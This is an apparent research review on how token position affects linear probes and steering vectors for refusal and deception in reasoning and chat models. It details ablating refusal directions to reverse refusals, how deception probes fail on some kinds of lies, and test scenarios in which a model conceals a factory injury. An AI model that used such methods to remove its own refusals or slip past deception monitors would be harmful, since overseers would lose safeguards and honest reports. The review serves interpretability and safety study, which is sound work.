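An experiment by Yin and colleagues gives better evidence that the model's decision really changes. They cut chains of thought short, inserted the end-of-thinking token and made the model answer immediately. With less reasoning, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often. The template is the same wherever the chain is cut, so it can't explain the difference alone. The refusal rate also measures the model's decision independently of the probe. Other researchers have also reported a weaker refusal signal after longer reasoning.

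Ri and colleagues found partly similar results when they compared answers with reasoning on and off. On the minority of prompts where reasoning changed the majority outcome, it tended to increase compliance in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, but to increase refusal in GPT-OSS-20B.

However, if the refusal rate in the experiment with shortened chains falls steadily as the cut moves later, the model is becoming less likely to refuse during the plateau, while the refusal score stays level. The probe would then be missing a gradual change in the decision, and the abrupt fall at the end would partly reflect the return to the token position it was trained on.

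### Other measurements from the middle of the chain

Ri and colleagues' separation measure dips in the middle of the chain, where the refusal score plateaus. They compared refusing and complying runs separately for harmful and harmless prompts, so a simple difference in harmfulness can't explain the separation.

The two results are compatible, and Ri and colleagues describe their findings as complementing the refusal cliff. The plateau is a high score on harmful prompts, while the separation measure compares runs that end in refusal with runs that end in compliance. Both patterns should appear if refusing and complying runs on harmful prompts both score high in the middle and diverge at the end. In that case, a monitor that relied on plateau scores couldn't predict which runs would end in refusal.

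*First Token Matters* is harder to reconcile with the plateau because it covers the same distilled Qwen-7B and Llama-8B models. Yang, Yu and colleagues report that preventing the drop at the first generated token keeps the projection onto their refusal vectors higher throughout the later reasoning. In the other study, the refusal score climbs to a plateau during this reasoning. In the middle of the chain, at least one of these fixed directions is probably measuring something other than the intention to refuse.

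### What probes trained at each position would show

A test of the competing explanations should use only harmful requests, with some runs that refuse and some that comply, ideally on the same prompts. A researcher could apply the old probe in the middle of the chain, train a new one there to predict the final outcome, and also stop the reasoning at that point to see how the model answers. The explanations lead to different expectations:

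| Explanation of the plateau | Old probe | New probe | Answers if the reasoning stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model leans towards refusing and changes later | high scores in both groups | predicts the final outcome poorly | mostly refusals |
| The old probe measures only harmfulness | high scores in both groups | separates the groups if the decision has formed | unrelated to the old probe's score |
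| An offset shift | high scores in both groups, but higher in refusing runs | separates the groups along a similar direction | agree with the old probe's ranking, but not its threshold |

The old probe's average score is high in every case, so the published plateau can't distinguish between them. Real results may also be mixed. In the invented example, a change in the harmfulness number causes the offset shift.

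Ri and colleagues came close to this test, but they trained their probes along the prompt and at the first token of the chain. For the rest of the chain, they report only the separation measure.

### A position check within the prompt

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) appears to offer some reassurance about the choice of token position. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Harmful answers roughly doubled, to 20% and 25%. Probes for whether a request was harmful stayed about 98% accurate, but probes for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The conclusions were the same whether they took activations at the "last non-padding token" or at the end of the prompt.

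The last non-padding token in this check is the last token of the prompt, including the chat template, so the model hasn't generated anything yet. The paper describes the other position inconsistently, once as the last token after encoding the prompt alone and once as an average over positions. Either way, both readings come from the prompt, so their agreement is not evidence about a chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues leave intermediate reasoning to future work.

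The refusal probe also had little accuracy to lose. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model refused about 91% of the harmful requests. At the first layer where the probe beat always guessing the same answer, its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 91.7% for guessing, a difference of about two prompts in 300. AUROC would have been a better measure because the classes were so unequal.

Zhu and colleagues did transfer one direction between positions. They extracted a safety direction at the end of complete replies, by contrasting a fixed refusal with a compliant answer, and used it to measure how fine-tuning had moved activations at the end of the prompt. Movement along this direction correlated with changes in the harmfulness of the answers, at 0.48 and 0.28. They interpret this to mean that answers became more harmful as activations moved away from safety. But negative movement means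 away from safety, so the positive correlations support this interpretation only if a rise in harmfulness counts as a negative change.

The chains of thought in this study somewhat support the idea that the plateau measures harmfulness. Among the harmful answers that followed visible reasoning, 67% came after the model had explicitly mentioned safety or ethics. A probe trained on refusals of dangerous requests could score such passages highly even when the model was going to comply.

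## Refusal vectors taken from the prompt, the reasoning and the end of thinking

Probes can't show which directions make a model refuse, so researchers also ablate a direction, or steer against it, and count how many refusals disappear. If the refusal direction rotates along the chain of thought, a vector from the prompt should remove fewer refusals than a vector from the reasoning. This prediction assumes that the two vectors are otherwise comparable, but the ones tested so far have not been fully comparable.

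### A "caution" direction in one model

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, began with one model, the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama. They collected 81 runs on harmful prompts, some ending in clear refusal and some in clear compliance. From these they computed two difference-in-means vectors at layer 17, one from the last three tokens of the chat template and the other from the first 150 tokens of the chain of thought. The model tended to be writing about legal or ethical consequences when its activations aligned with the second vector, so the researchers named this vector the caution direction.

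They then ablated each vector at every layer and token, on 116 prompts that the model had refused. Ablating the caution direction raised the average compliance score from 0.01 to 0.71, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in the resampling experiments. Ablating the end-of-prompt vector gave 0.06, but this rise isn't an effect of the ablation. The prompts had been chosen for scoring below 0.03, and the unmodified model averaged 0.14 when it answered them five more times.

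The caution direction worked mainly through the reasoning. Ablating a slightly better version of the vector at all tokens gave a score of 0.78, and ablating it only at the reasoning tokens gave 0.69. When Yamaguchi and colleagues added the vector to runs that would otherwise have complied, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.24, or to 0.34 if they added it only during the reasoning.

They concluded that this model mostly decides whether to refuse during its chain of thought. That may be right, but the prompt vector's failure doesn't show that a refusal direction exists at the prompt and later rotates. All 81 prompts came from one collection of harmful instructions, and the outcome in this model often depends on its first sentence of reasoning. Refusing and complying runs would then have similar activations at the end of the prompt, and the difference between their averages would be mostly noise.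 The probe results fit this explanation, since the probes predicted the outcome better from the reasoning than from the end of the prompt.

### The comparison in four models

The revised version of the paper, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, repeats the comparison in four models with far more data. The prompt vector is now an average over the end-of-prompt tokens, and the reasoning vector is one over every token of the chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues again ablated each vector at all layers and positions. They tested 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, with up to 25 outputs per prompt, and counted unfinished outputs as 0.

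| Model | Score, reasoning vector | Score, prompt vector | Unfinished, reasoning vector | Unfinished, prompt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.519 | 0.562 | 4.1% | 39.9% |

The reasoning vector has a clear advantage only on the distilled Llama model. On the other three models it does slightly worse, but 24 prompts are too few to establish such small differences. The scores had standard deviations between 0.28 and 0.49. If each prompt counts as one observation with that much scatter, the gap is nearly six standard errors for the Llama model and about one or less for the others.

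The last row needs correcting for unfinished outputs. With the prompt vector ablated, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its outputs, sometimes because it repeated itself endlessly or wrote gibberish. Leaving out unfinished outputs raises the prompt vector's score from 0.562 to about 0.94, but the reasoning vector's only to about 0.54. This makes the prompt vector look far more effective, but the finished outputs may come from the prompts where refusal was easiest to remove. The high rate of unfinished outputs also shows that ablating the prompt vector affects more than refusal.

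The full test set has 487 prompts, including many that the models usually answer. These are the percentages that count as refusals, with an average score below 0.4:

| Intervention | Distilled Llama | Distilled Qwen | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 29.8% | 60.0% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning vector ablated | 0.4% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Prompt vector ablated | 10.1% | 4.1% | 8.5% | 7.0% |

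In three of the models, ablating the two vectors gave results within four percentage points of each other. Even in the distilled Llama model, ablating the prompt vector cut refusals by about three quarters, though it worked poorly on the 24 prompts that every model refuses.

These numbers are evidence that a prompt vector matters for refusal in a reasoning model, but weaker evidence that it keeps its meaning at later tokens. Ablation at every position includes the prompt, so the model may have interpreted the request differently from the start and therefore written a different chain. Ablating the prompt vector only at the reasoning tokens would distinguish this explanation from a direct effect at those tokens, but Yamaguchi and colleagues ran that test only for the caution direction.

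Ablation also lowered scores on benchmarks of competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult general reasoning in all but two comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. Refusal ablation in chat models had done very little such damage. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the damage only for the reasoning vector, so it's unclear whether ablating the prompt vector would do less. The reasoning vector is an average over an entire chain of thought, so it could easily include something that the model needs for reasoning in general.

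### Differences besides position

The two vectors come from different labels. For the prompt vector, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept prompts on which at least 80% of the 25 answers clearly refused or at least 80% clearly complied. For the reasoning vector, they kept individual chains whose five answers all agreed. If a prompt's outcome depends on the chain, with half its chains leading to refusal and half to compliance, those chains contribute to both sides of the reasoning vector, but the prompt is excluded from the prompt vector.

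The prompt labels also make it harder to separate refusal from harmfulness, because prompts that a model nearly always refuses are probably more harmful, on average, than prompts it nearly always answers. The chain labels at least allow some comparisons within a single prompt.

The reasoning vectors also came from later layers (19 to 23) than the prompt vectors (15 to 17). For each model and each kind of vector, Yamaguchi and colleagues tried all the layers on some of the held-out prompts and chose one that removed refusals while keeping the output coherent. The difference in layers could change what the vectors contain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chat model closest to the distilled Llama, *HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and falls in layers 20 to 28. If the distilled model has a similar structure, its prompt vector from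 layer 15 probably mixes harmfulness and refusal more than its reasoning vector from layer 23 does.

A refusal vector averaged over a whole chain comes mostly from tokens in the middle, where Ri and colleagues found refusing and complying chains hardest to tell apart. The vector may still be good, because averaging many tokens cancels some of the noise. But the average also includes sentences in which the model says it should decline, so wording is a confound here too.

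### Interpreting a low cosine

Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the cosines between the prompt and reasoning directions as generally quite low and suggest that several directions contribute to refusal. They compared the directions layer by layer, but the vectors they ablated came from different layers, so these cosines don't describe the pairs in the tables above.

A low cosine also needn't stop one direction from doing the other's job, as the earlier examples with uneven noise showed. And some of the difference may be sampling error. Suppose two positions share exactly the same refusal direction. Let the class averages be $g$ apart, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, and let a researcher estimate a difference in means at each position from $n$ runs per class. Each estimate then contains a random vector whose squared length is about $2d\sigma^2/n$. If the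 noise at the two positions is independent, the expected cosine is roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{g^2}{g^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions, 100 runs per class and a gap of $4\sigma$, this cosine is only 0.16, even though the true direction hasn't moved. If the noise is confined to 100 dimensions, it is 0.89. Real activations fall somewhere between these cases, so the split-half ceiling is important. It would matter most for GPT-OSS-20B, which refuses 93% of the test prompts. At that rate, fewer than about 100 of its roughly 1,460 training prompts could have counted as consistently complying.

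GPT-OSS-20B offers some evidence of a real change. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.977 between its refusal and harm directions at the instruction token, but 0.49 inside the reasoning. The first value is almost guaranteed to be high, because the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts. The drop could mean that the refusal direction depends less on the harmfulness of the request once the model is reasoning, or only that the sets used to compute the two directions overlap less there.

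### Different vectors with the same effect

In chat models, vectors that point in different directions can steer refusal in almost the same way. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In one model, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding any of the vectors made the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, and the balance between the two was roughly the same for every vector. The choice of vector mainly affected the style of the refusals.

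Ablating the vectors distinguished them better than adding them did. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for dangerous requests, the model largely stopped refusing those requests, but it still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Finding that two vectors have the same effect when added is therefore weak evidence that they represent the same thing, and finding similar effects from ablation is somewhat stronger evidence.

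Steering with a refusal vector works even if the vector comes from another model. *First Token Matters* also steered its distilled models with refusal vectors from their chat counterparts. In the distilled Llama model, the share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 45% to 21% when the vectors pushed towards refusal, and rose to 75% when they pushed away from it. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share fell from 59% to 27% and rose to 87%, respectively. The chat models had never written a long chain of thought, so their vectors can't contain anything specific to one.

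The sharp drop in these vectors' projection at the first generated token evidently doesn't mean the distilled models stopped responding to the direction.

### Keeping, removing and rewriting the reasoning

In a reasoning model, a steering vector can change the activations from which the model writes its answer, or it can change the chain of thought, which the model then reads as it writes the answer. Yang and colleagues separated these two effects in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using the distilled Llama model and 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. The model refused all 100 in their setup.

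They computed one vector at the last end-of-prompt token and one at the last end-of-thinking token, each time by subtracting the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful instructions that the model refused. They then pushed activations away from refusal at all token positions and varied what happened to the chain:

| Vector | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
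| none | original | 0% |
| end of prompt | original, kept fixed | 39% |
| end of thinking | original, kept fixed | 43% |
| end of prompt | removed | 70% |
| end of prompt | rewritten under steering | 94% |
| none | the rewritten chain, kept after steering stops | 48% |

Four of these results compare the original chain with the rewritten one, each with and without steering by the end-of-prompt vector. Steering raised compliance from 0% to 39% with the original chain and from 48% to 94% with the rewritten one, so its direct effect was about 39 to 46 percentage points. Replacing the original chain with the rewritten one added 48 points without steering and 55 points with it. Slightly more than half of the total effect therefore came from the text that the vector caused the model to write.

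This fits how the model generates text. Steering at the start changes the first sentences of the chain, and the model continues from those, so the chain soon contains reasons to answer. When the original chain is kept, the answer follows several paragraphs of reasons to refuse. Attention can bring those reasons back into the activations at every token of the answer, and the steering has to overcome them each time.

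It also limits what steering can show about drift. If a prompt vector reverses a refusal while the model writes freely, it may do so by changing only the first few sentences. The vector might then represent something else, or nothing, at token 1,000, and the final result would look the same. The fixed chain gives a better test because the vector has no influence on the reasoning text. At 39%, the effect was still substantial. But Yang and colleagues steered all positions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect at late tokens.

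Where the vector was extracted made little difference. With 100 prompts, the gap between 39% and 43% is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. Rewriting the chain, by contrast, raised the result for the same prompt vector by 55 points. However, the two vectors were compared only with the original chain, on the grounds that the end-of-thinking token doesn't exist until the reasoning is over. A vector can be added anywhere once computed, so the end-of-thinking vector could also be used to steer the reasoning. Without that experiment, we don't know whether the two vectors would also perform similarly when the model is free to rewrite its chain.

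Text alone can reverse refusals in GPT-OSS-20B too. In small tests, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* started the model's reasoning with a written analysis of the request. Analysis that excused the request turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance (5 of 10 when repeated). Analysis that condemned harmless requests led to refusal in all 7 cases. When the text excused the request, the projection onto the refusal direction moved towards compliance, but projections onto about one in five random directions moved just as far, so the movement is not good evidence that the model's refusal signal weakened.

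### Missing baselines

The 70% result with no reasoning suggests that the original chain protects the refusal, but there is no matching run with both reasoning and steering turned off. Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning off changes the majority outcome on some prompts, so part of the 70% may come from removing the reasoning rather than from the vector. It's also possible that the unsteered model refuses every prompt without its chain, in which case the vector accounts for the whole 70%.

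The 0% baseline is also odd. JailbreakBench contains exactly 100 harmful instructions, so Yang and colleagues appear to have used the whole set. In other studies, the same model gave harmful answers to 32% or 45% of it. Some of the gap may come from their deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and some from a different judge. Even so, many of these prompts are probably borderline for this model, and on a borderline prompt almost any disturbance that changes the opening sentence could lead to compliance. A random vector might therefore produce some of the 94%, and a run with random vectors of the same length would measure how much.

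The steering results are also from the best layer, which tends to inflate them. The classifier that labelled the answers agreed with human judgments on 86% of 50 examples. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" recognised only 36% of the refusals, which suggests that the phrase-based training labels in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* could have missed many refusals in similar models.

### Opposite results for the same position and model

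Both research groups tested an end-of-prompt vector on the distilled Llama model while it generated a new chain of thought. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, the average score was 0.294 on the 24 prompts that every model refuses. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model complied with 94% of the prompts. The two vectors came from almost the same place in the text, so something else must explain the difference in results.

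The prompts, the scoring and the operation all differ. A compliance rate is easier to raise than a score that also rewards detail. Ablation sets the projection to zero, while subtraction can push it well past zero, into the range typical of harmless requests or beyond.

The choice of which prompts to compare may matter most. Yang and colleagues compared refused harmful instructions with harmless ones, so their vector includes the difference between a dangerous request and an ordinary one. Subtracting that vector could make the model treat a dangerous request as ordinary and reason accordingly. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared prompts the model refuses with other harmful or borderline prompts that it answers. This comes closer to isolating refusal, but much of what separates refusal from compliance in this model isn't yet determined at the end of the prompt, so the vector has less to capture.

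Changing the contrast and the operation, at the same token position in the same model, turned a weak prompt vector into one that reversed nearly every refusal, so it would be misleading to attribute either result to token position.

### Just before or just after the behaviour

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of position more cleanly, using chat models. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, they kept the steering procedure the same and changed only the activations used to build the vectors. They tested three models on several kinds of behaviour, such as mentioning a given object, writing in a given style and refusing. They counted steering as successful if the model showed the behaviour and still wrote readable text.

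| Source of the vector | Average success |
|---|---|
| Prompt only, last token | 0.476 |
| Prompt and answer, average over all tokens | 0.426 |
| Prompt only, average over all tokens | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer, last token | 0.248 |
| Answer only, last token | 0.216 |
| Answer only, average over all tokens | 0.198 |

Vectors taken from answers alone worked worst, even though the answers openly contained the behaviour. Ye and colleagues propose that activations taken just before the model produces the behaviour steer best. After the behaviour, the activations mostly reflect what the model has already written. This would also explain why a position can be excellent for a probe but poor for a steering vector.

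This gives a less clear prediction for a reasoning model. The best vector might come from the end-of-thinking token, which is the last token before a written refusal, or from the end of the prompt, which comes just before the model starts the cautious reasoning that often leads to the refusal. Yang and colleagues found the two positions about equally good with the chain fixed. An average over the whole chain includes many activations from after the first cautious sentence, so Ye and colleagues' account suggests that it should do worse than the end of the prompt. It did slightly worse in three of Yamaguchi and colleagues' models, but much better in the distilled Llama model.

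### Three vectors in GPT-OSS-120B

GPT-OSS-20B often failed to finish its answers after its prompt vector was removed. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a similar problem in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. An ordinary refusal vector in that model separates its classes better than any other vector in the study, but steering with it was brittle and sent the model into endless deliberation. This direction might work very well in a monitor, but it is a bad one for controlling the model.

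The case study identifies two other vectors. One tracks how harmful the request seems before the model starts reasoning. Steering along it changed behaviour smoothly, but strong steering reduced general ability. The other, the mismatch vector, tracks whether the chain of thought fits the prompt. Steering along it in one direction made the model switch abruptly to complying, while the opposite direction made it express doubt about its own reasoning and repeat itself.

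A direction of this kind can't exist at the end of the prompt, at least not with the same meaning, because there is no reasoning yet to compare with the prompt. A prompt vector may therefore miss it. It might also affect the fixed-chain experiment, in which Yang and colleagues pushed the activations towards compliance while the text still supported refusal. If the distilled Llama model has a similar mismatch signal, this conflict could itself change how much the model relies on its reasoning, and 39% would then be a poor estimate of the direct effect in normal use.

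The case study also found that, on some prompts, reversing the refusal required both steering along the mismatch vector and giving the model a harmless chain of thought. It interprets this to mean that refusal in this model depends on an early impression of harm, the written reasoning, and a signal that determines which of the two prevails. If so, a single refusal direction would combine these factors in proportions that change as the model writes.

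### One contrast, two meanings

A small informal experiment with the distilled Llama model shows how the same contrast can mean different things at different positions. The researcher fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems to write irrelevant reasoning but still finish with the correct answer. The researcher then subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's at two positions, which gave one vector at the start of the reasoning and another just after its end.

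Subtracting the first vector from the fine-tuned model made its reasoning coherent again. Subtracting the second made its answers less helpful and more like the useless reasoning before them. These effects seem opposite, even though the vectors nominally represent the same change at different positions.

A simpler explanation is that the same labels marked different behaviours at the two positions. At the start of the chain, the fine-tuned model differs from the original because it is about to write something irrelevant. After the chain, it differs because it has to ignore what it wrote to answer correctly. Removing the first difference restores sensible reasoning, and removing the second makes the model rely on its useless reasoning.

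The experiment was exploratory, the steered text was often ungrammatical or repetitive, and the vectors had little effect on the original model. The experiment also didn't involve refusal, but the same thing could happen with refusal labels. The label "this run will end in a refusal" may correspond to a dangerous request at the end of the prompt, a cautious line of argument in the middle of the chain, and an imminent apology at the end of thinking. Vectors from these positions could then have different effects even if none of the underlying directions had rotated.

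## Deception directions before and after the model starts to write

A refusal probe has something to detect before the model writes anything, because the dangerous request is already in the prompt. A deception probe may have nothing to detect at that point, since the prompt may contain only a reason to lie, and whether the model lies may become detectable only as it writes. A probe can then perform at chance at the end of the prompt and perform well a hundred tokens later, even though no direction has moved.

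It also matters whether the model was told to lie. Deception can be instructed, meaning the prompt tells the model to deceive, or spontaneous, meaning the model has an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Luikham used GPT-5 mini to generate scenarios of both kinds, then tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model, on them. In one instructed scenario, a delivery vehicle needed remote help to finish a job. The system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) tells the model to answer deceptively, and the user asks whether the vehicle finished on its own. In one spontaneous scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker. The factory faces heavy fines if the model reports the failure, and the user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

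In the instructed scenario, the model has already processed an explicit instruction to deceive by the last prompt token. In the spontaneous scenario, honest and deceptive runs can follow very similar prompts.

### Probes trained on orders to deceive

Many deception probes are trained on instructed deception, because the instruction supplies the label. The usual design comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They presented the same factual statement as the model's reply under two prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be honest and the other asking it to pretend to be dishonest. They then trained a logistic probe to distinguish the two cases using the activations at the reply's tokens, leaving out the last five so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the finished statement was true.

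The words of the reply are identical in both cases, so the probe has to detect how an instruction in the prompt changes the activations of later tokens. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original probe scored AUROCs above 0.96 on tests of behaviors such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming. In the paper's own experiments, a probe of this design also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

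### Spontaneous deception at the last prompt token

Luikham used a language model to label the spontaneous responses and balanced the honest and deceptive ones within each list of temptations. The following results are for logistic probes at layer 35 of 80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive responses, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
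|---|---|---|---|
| instructed, response | instructed, response | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| spontaneous, response | instructed, response | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| spontaneous, response | spontaneous, response | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| instructed, last prompt token | spontaneous, response | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| spontaneous, last prompt token | spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.53 | 0.60 |

At the last prompt token, a linear probe barely predicted whether the model would deceive without being told to. Luikham used deterministic decoding, so each prompt led to one fixed response. The activations over the whole prompt therefore determined whether the model would deceive, but a linear probe on one token couldn't extract this. The model may not compute what to say until it writes the first words of the reply.

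The score of 0.93 over the response is less impressive than it looks, because the response already contains the lie. If deceptive replies in these scenarios tend to deny things and honest ones tend to admit them, a probe can score well by detecting denials.

### A prompt probe moved to the response

The 0.89 in the table comes from a probe that Luikham trained on instructed deception at the last prompt token and tested on spontaneous deception over the response. Probes trained on instructed deception at response tokens did worse on the same test, even though their training and test positions matched. They had separated instructed responses perfectly at every layer tested, so they may have relied on something specific to following an instruction.

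This transfer depended heavily on the layer. With one random seed, balanced accuracy was 0.50 at layers 20 and 25, 0.64 at layer 30, 0.87 at layer 35 and 0.85 at layer 40. Testing only layer 20 would have made the prompt probe look useless on the response.

Even that conclusion might have been wrong. A probe gets a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 when it puts every response in the same class, which could happen if the offset shifts between the prompt and the response. Luikham reports AUROC only for layer 35, so it is unclear whether the direction failed at layer 20 or only the threshold did.

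The cosines are also hard to interpret. Over the response tokens at layer 35, the difference-in-means directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last prompt token, the cosines were 0.05 and 0.01, and random vectors would give about 0.01. The two kinds of deception could have unrelated representations at the prompt and more similar ones later, or the estimated direction for spontaneous deception at the last prompt token could be mostly noise, because there was very little signal for it there.

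### Vectors from the prompt steer better

If the spontaneous direction at the prompt were only noise, it should steer no better than a random vector. In fact it steered well. Luikham scaled the vectors to the same length, added them to all tokens at layers 19 to 32, and had a language model score the deception in each response from 0 to 100. These are the scores on spontaneous scenarios after subtracting or adding each vector once:

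| Deception scored, and data behind the vector | No steering | Prompt vector subtracted | Response vector subtracted | Prompt vector added | Response vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, instructed | 6.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 84.8 | 41.0 |
| Fabrication, spontaneous | 6.2 | 3.6 | 20.4 | 45.9 | 40.8 |
| Omission, instructed | 49.7 | 17.4 | 26.3 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Omission, spontaneous | 49.7 | 14.0 | 55.2 | 87.8 | 77.8 |

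Subtracting random vectors gave scores of 4 to 11 for fabrication and 45 to 60 for omission. Luikham ran the same comparisons on the instructed scenarios, bringing the total at this strength to 16 comparisons. The prompt vector had the larger intended effect in 15 of them. Subtracting the spontaneous response vector made fabrication more common, although the text remained coherent.

Response vectors also damaged the model more than prompt vectors did. Luikham measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. It was 4.8 without steering, 7 to 9 with a prompt vector subtracted, and 14 to 65 with a response vector subtracted. The weaker results for response vectors might therefore be a side effect of steering too strongly with them.

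The published figures allow a fairer comparison, because subtracting half a response vector gives a perplexity of 7 to 8, about the same as subtracting a whole prompt vector. At these strengths, the prompt vectors still reduced deception more in six of eight comparisons, often by a lot. On prompts that ordered the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed prompt vector lowered the score from 91 to 7, while subtracting half the response vector lowered it only to 76. The two exceptions were for spontaneous fabrication, where the unsteered score was only 6.2, so there was little to reduce.

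### Why a poor probe can give a good vector

The difference in layers mentioned earlier can't be the main reason for the mismatch between Luikham's probes and steering vectors. Even at layers 20 and 25, the layers used for steering, probes for spontaneous deception at the last prompt token had balanced accuracies of only 0.58 and 0.57.

Part of the explanation may be that a probe has to classify single examples, while a steering vector is computed from averages. Under the round-noise formula, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about $0.37\sigma$ between the class averages along the probe, so the two classes overlap heavily. But with 200 examples in each class, the standard error of the gap is only $0.1\sigma$, so the gap is still detectable in the averages. Rescaling the vector to a standard length then turns this small difference into a large push. Noise in the other dimensions would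 dilute the vector, so this explanation works only if the noise is concentrated in relatively few of them.

A simpler explanation for the instructed vectors is that adding one may have much the same effect as ordering the model to deceive, since the difference between the classes at the last prompt token comes from such an order. With the instructed fabrication vector added, the model scored 85 on scenarios that contained no order to deceive, close to the 91 it scored when told to fabricate. Activations from the response also reflect the consequences of deceiving, such as the wording of a denial, and adding those need not make the model lie. Ye and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for other behaviours, including refusal.

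Steering can be sensitive to even smaller changes in position. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compared vectors for 512 concepts from four neighbouring template tokens at the end of the prompt. The choice of token greatly affected how well the vectors steered.

The best position for reading a behaviour can therefore differ from the best position for obtaining a steering vector. A prompt vector that steers well at later tokens is weak evidence that a prompt probe will work at those tokens. A probe's failure at the prompt doesn't rule out getting a useful steering vector from the prompt.

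Luikham's evidence has clear limits. It comes from a single-author study of one chat model, and the response tokens are part of the answer rather than a chain of thought, so the model may already be lying at the first of them. A reasoning model could discuss its incentive for hundreds of tokens before it answers, and the signal might become readable anywhere in that stretch. The language model that scored the responses for deception agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication cases and 82% of omission cases.

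### Token choice across 2,000 probes

Natarajan and colleagues' experiments suggest that token position affects probe performance much less than the training contrast does. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, varying the pair of honest and dishonest prompts, the facts in the replies, the layer, and the tokens supplying the activations. They used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

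| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the replies | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference because variance is measured in squared units. In standard deviations, the effect of token choice in Gemma was still small, about a tenth of the effect of the prompts ($\sqrt{0.6/70.6} \approx 0.09$).

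But these results cover a narrow range of positions. Four of the five options used the first five tokens of the reply, the first ten, all but the last five, or all but the last ten, and the fifth used only chat-template tokens. None came from a chain of thought, and the replies were short factual statements. A factor also explains little variance if it barely varies, and the prompts varied much more widely than the positions. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate pairs for 16 kinds of deception, 34 different framings of honesty and seven harmless behaviours such as joking.

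An analysis of variance can also miss an effect that changes sign. If late tokens help probes for concealment and hurt probes for exaggeration by the same amount, token choice has no average effect, and the difference appears as an interaction or as part of the unexplained variance, which was 23.6% in Gemma.

The results therefore suggest that, within a short reply, the choice of contrast matters far more than the choice of tokens. They don't show whether a probe trained on prompt tokens would still work after 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

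### Different lies, different directions

The prompts matter so much because a probe for one kind of lie may do badly on another. Across ten test datasets, the default probe in Natarajan and colleagues' study averaged an AUROC of 0.69. The best single alternative reached 0.72, and choosing the best deception-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.80. New probes trained on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of this performance may come from dataset-specific wording, but a linear probe could clearly separate the classes in each dataset.

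In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found an even larger gap in Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter chat model. They asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and took the activations at that point. A probe trained on other lies averaged an AUROC of 0.41 over four datasets. New probes trained on each dataset averaged 0.93. The token was the same for both, so token position can't explain the first probe's failure.

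In one of those datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has elsewhere answered correctly. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard instructed probe at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually ranked them below honest answers. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked them well but caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which could be another offset shift.

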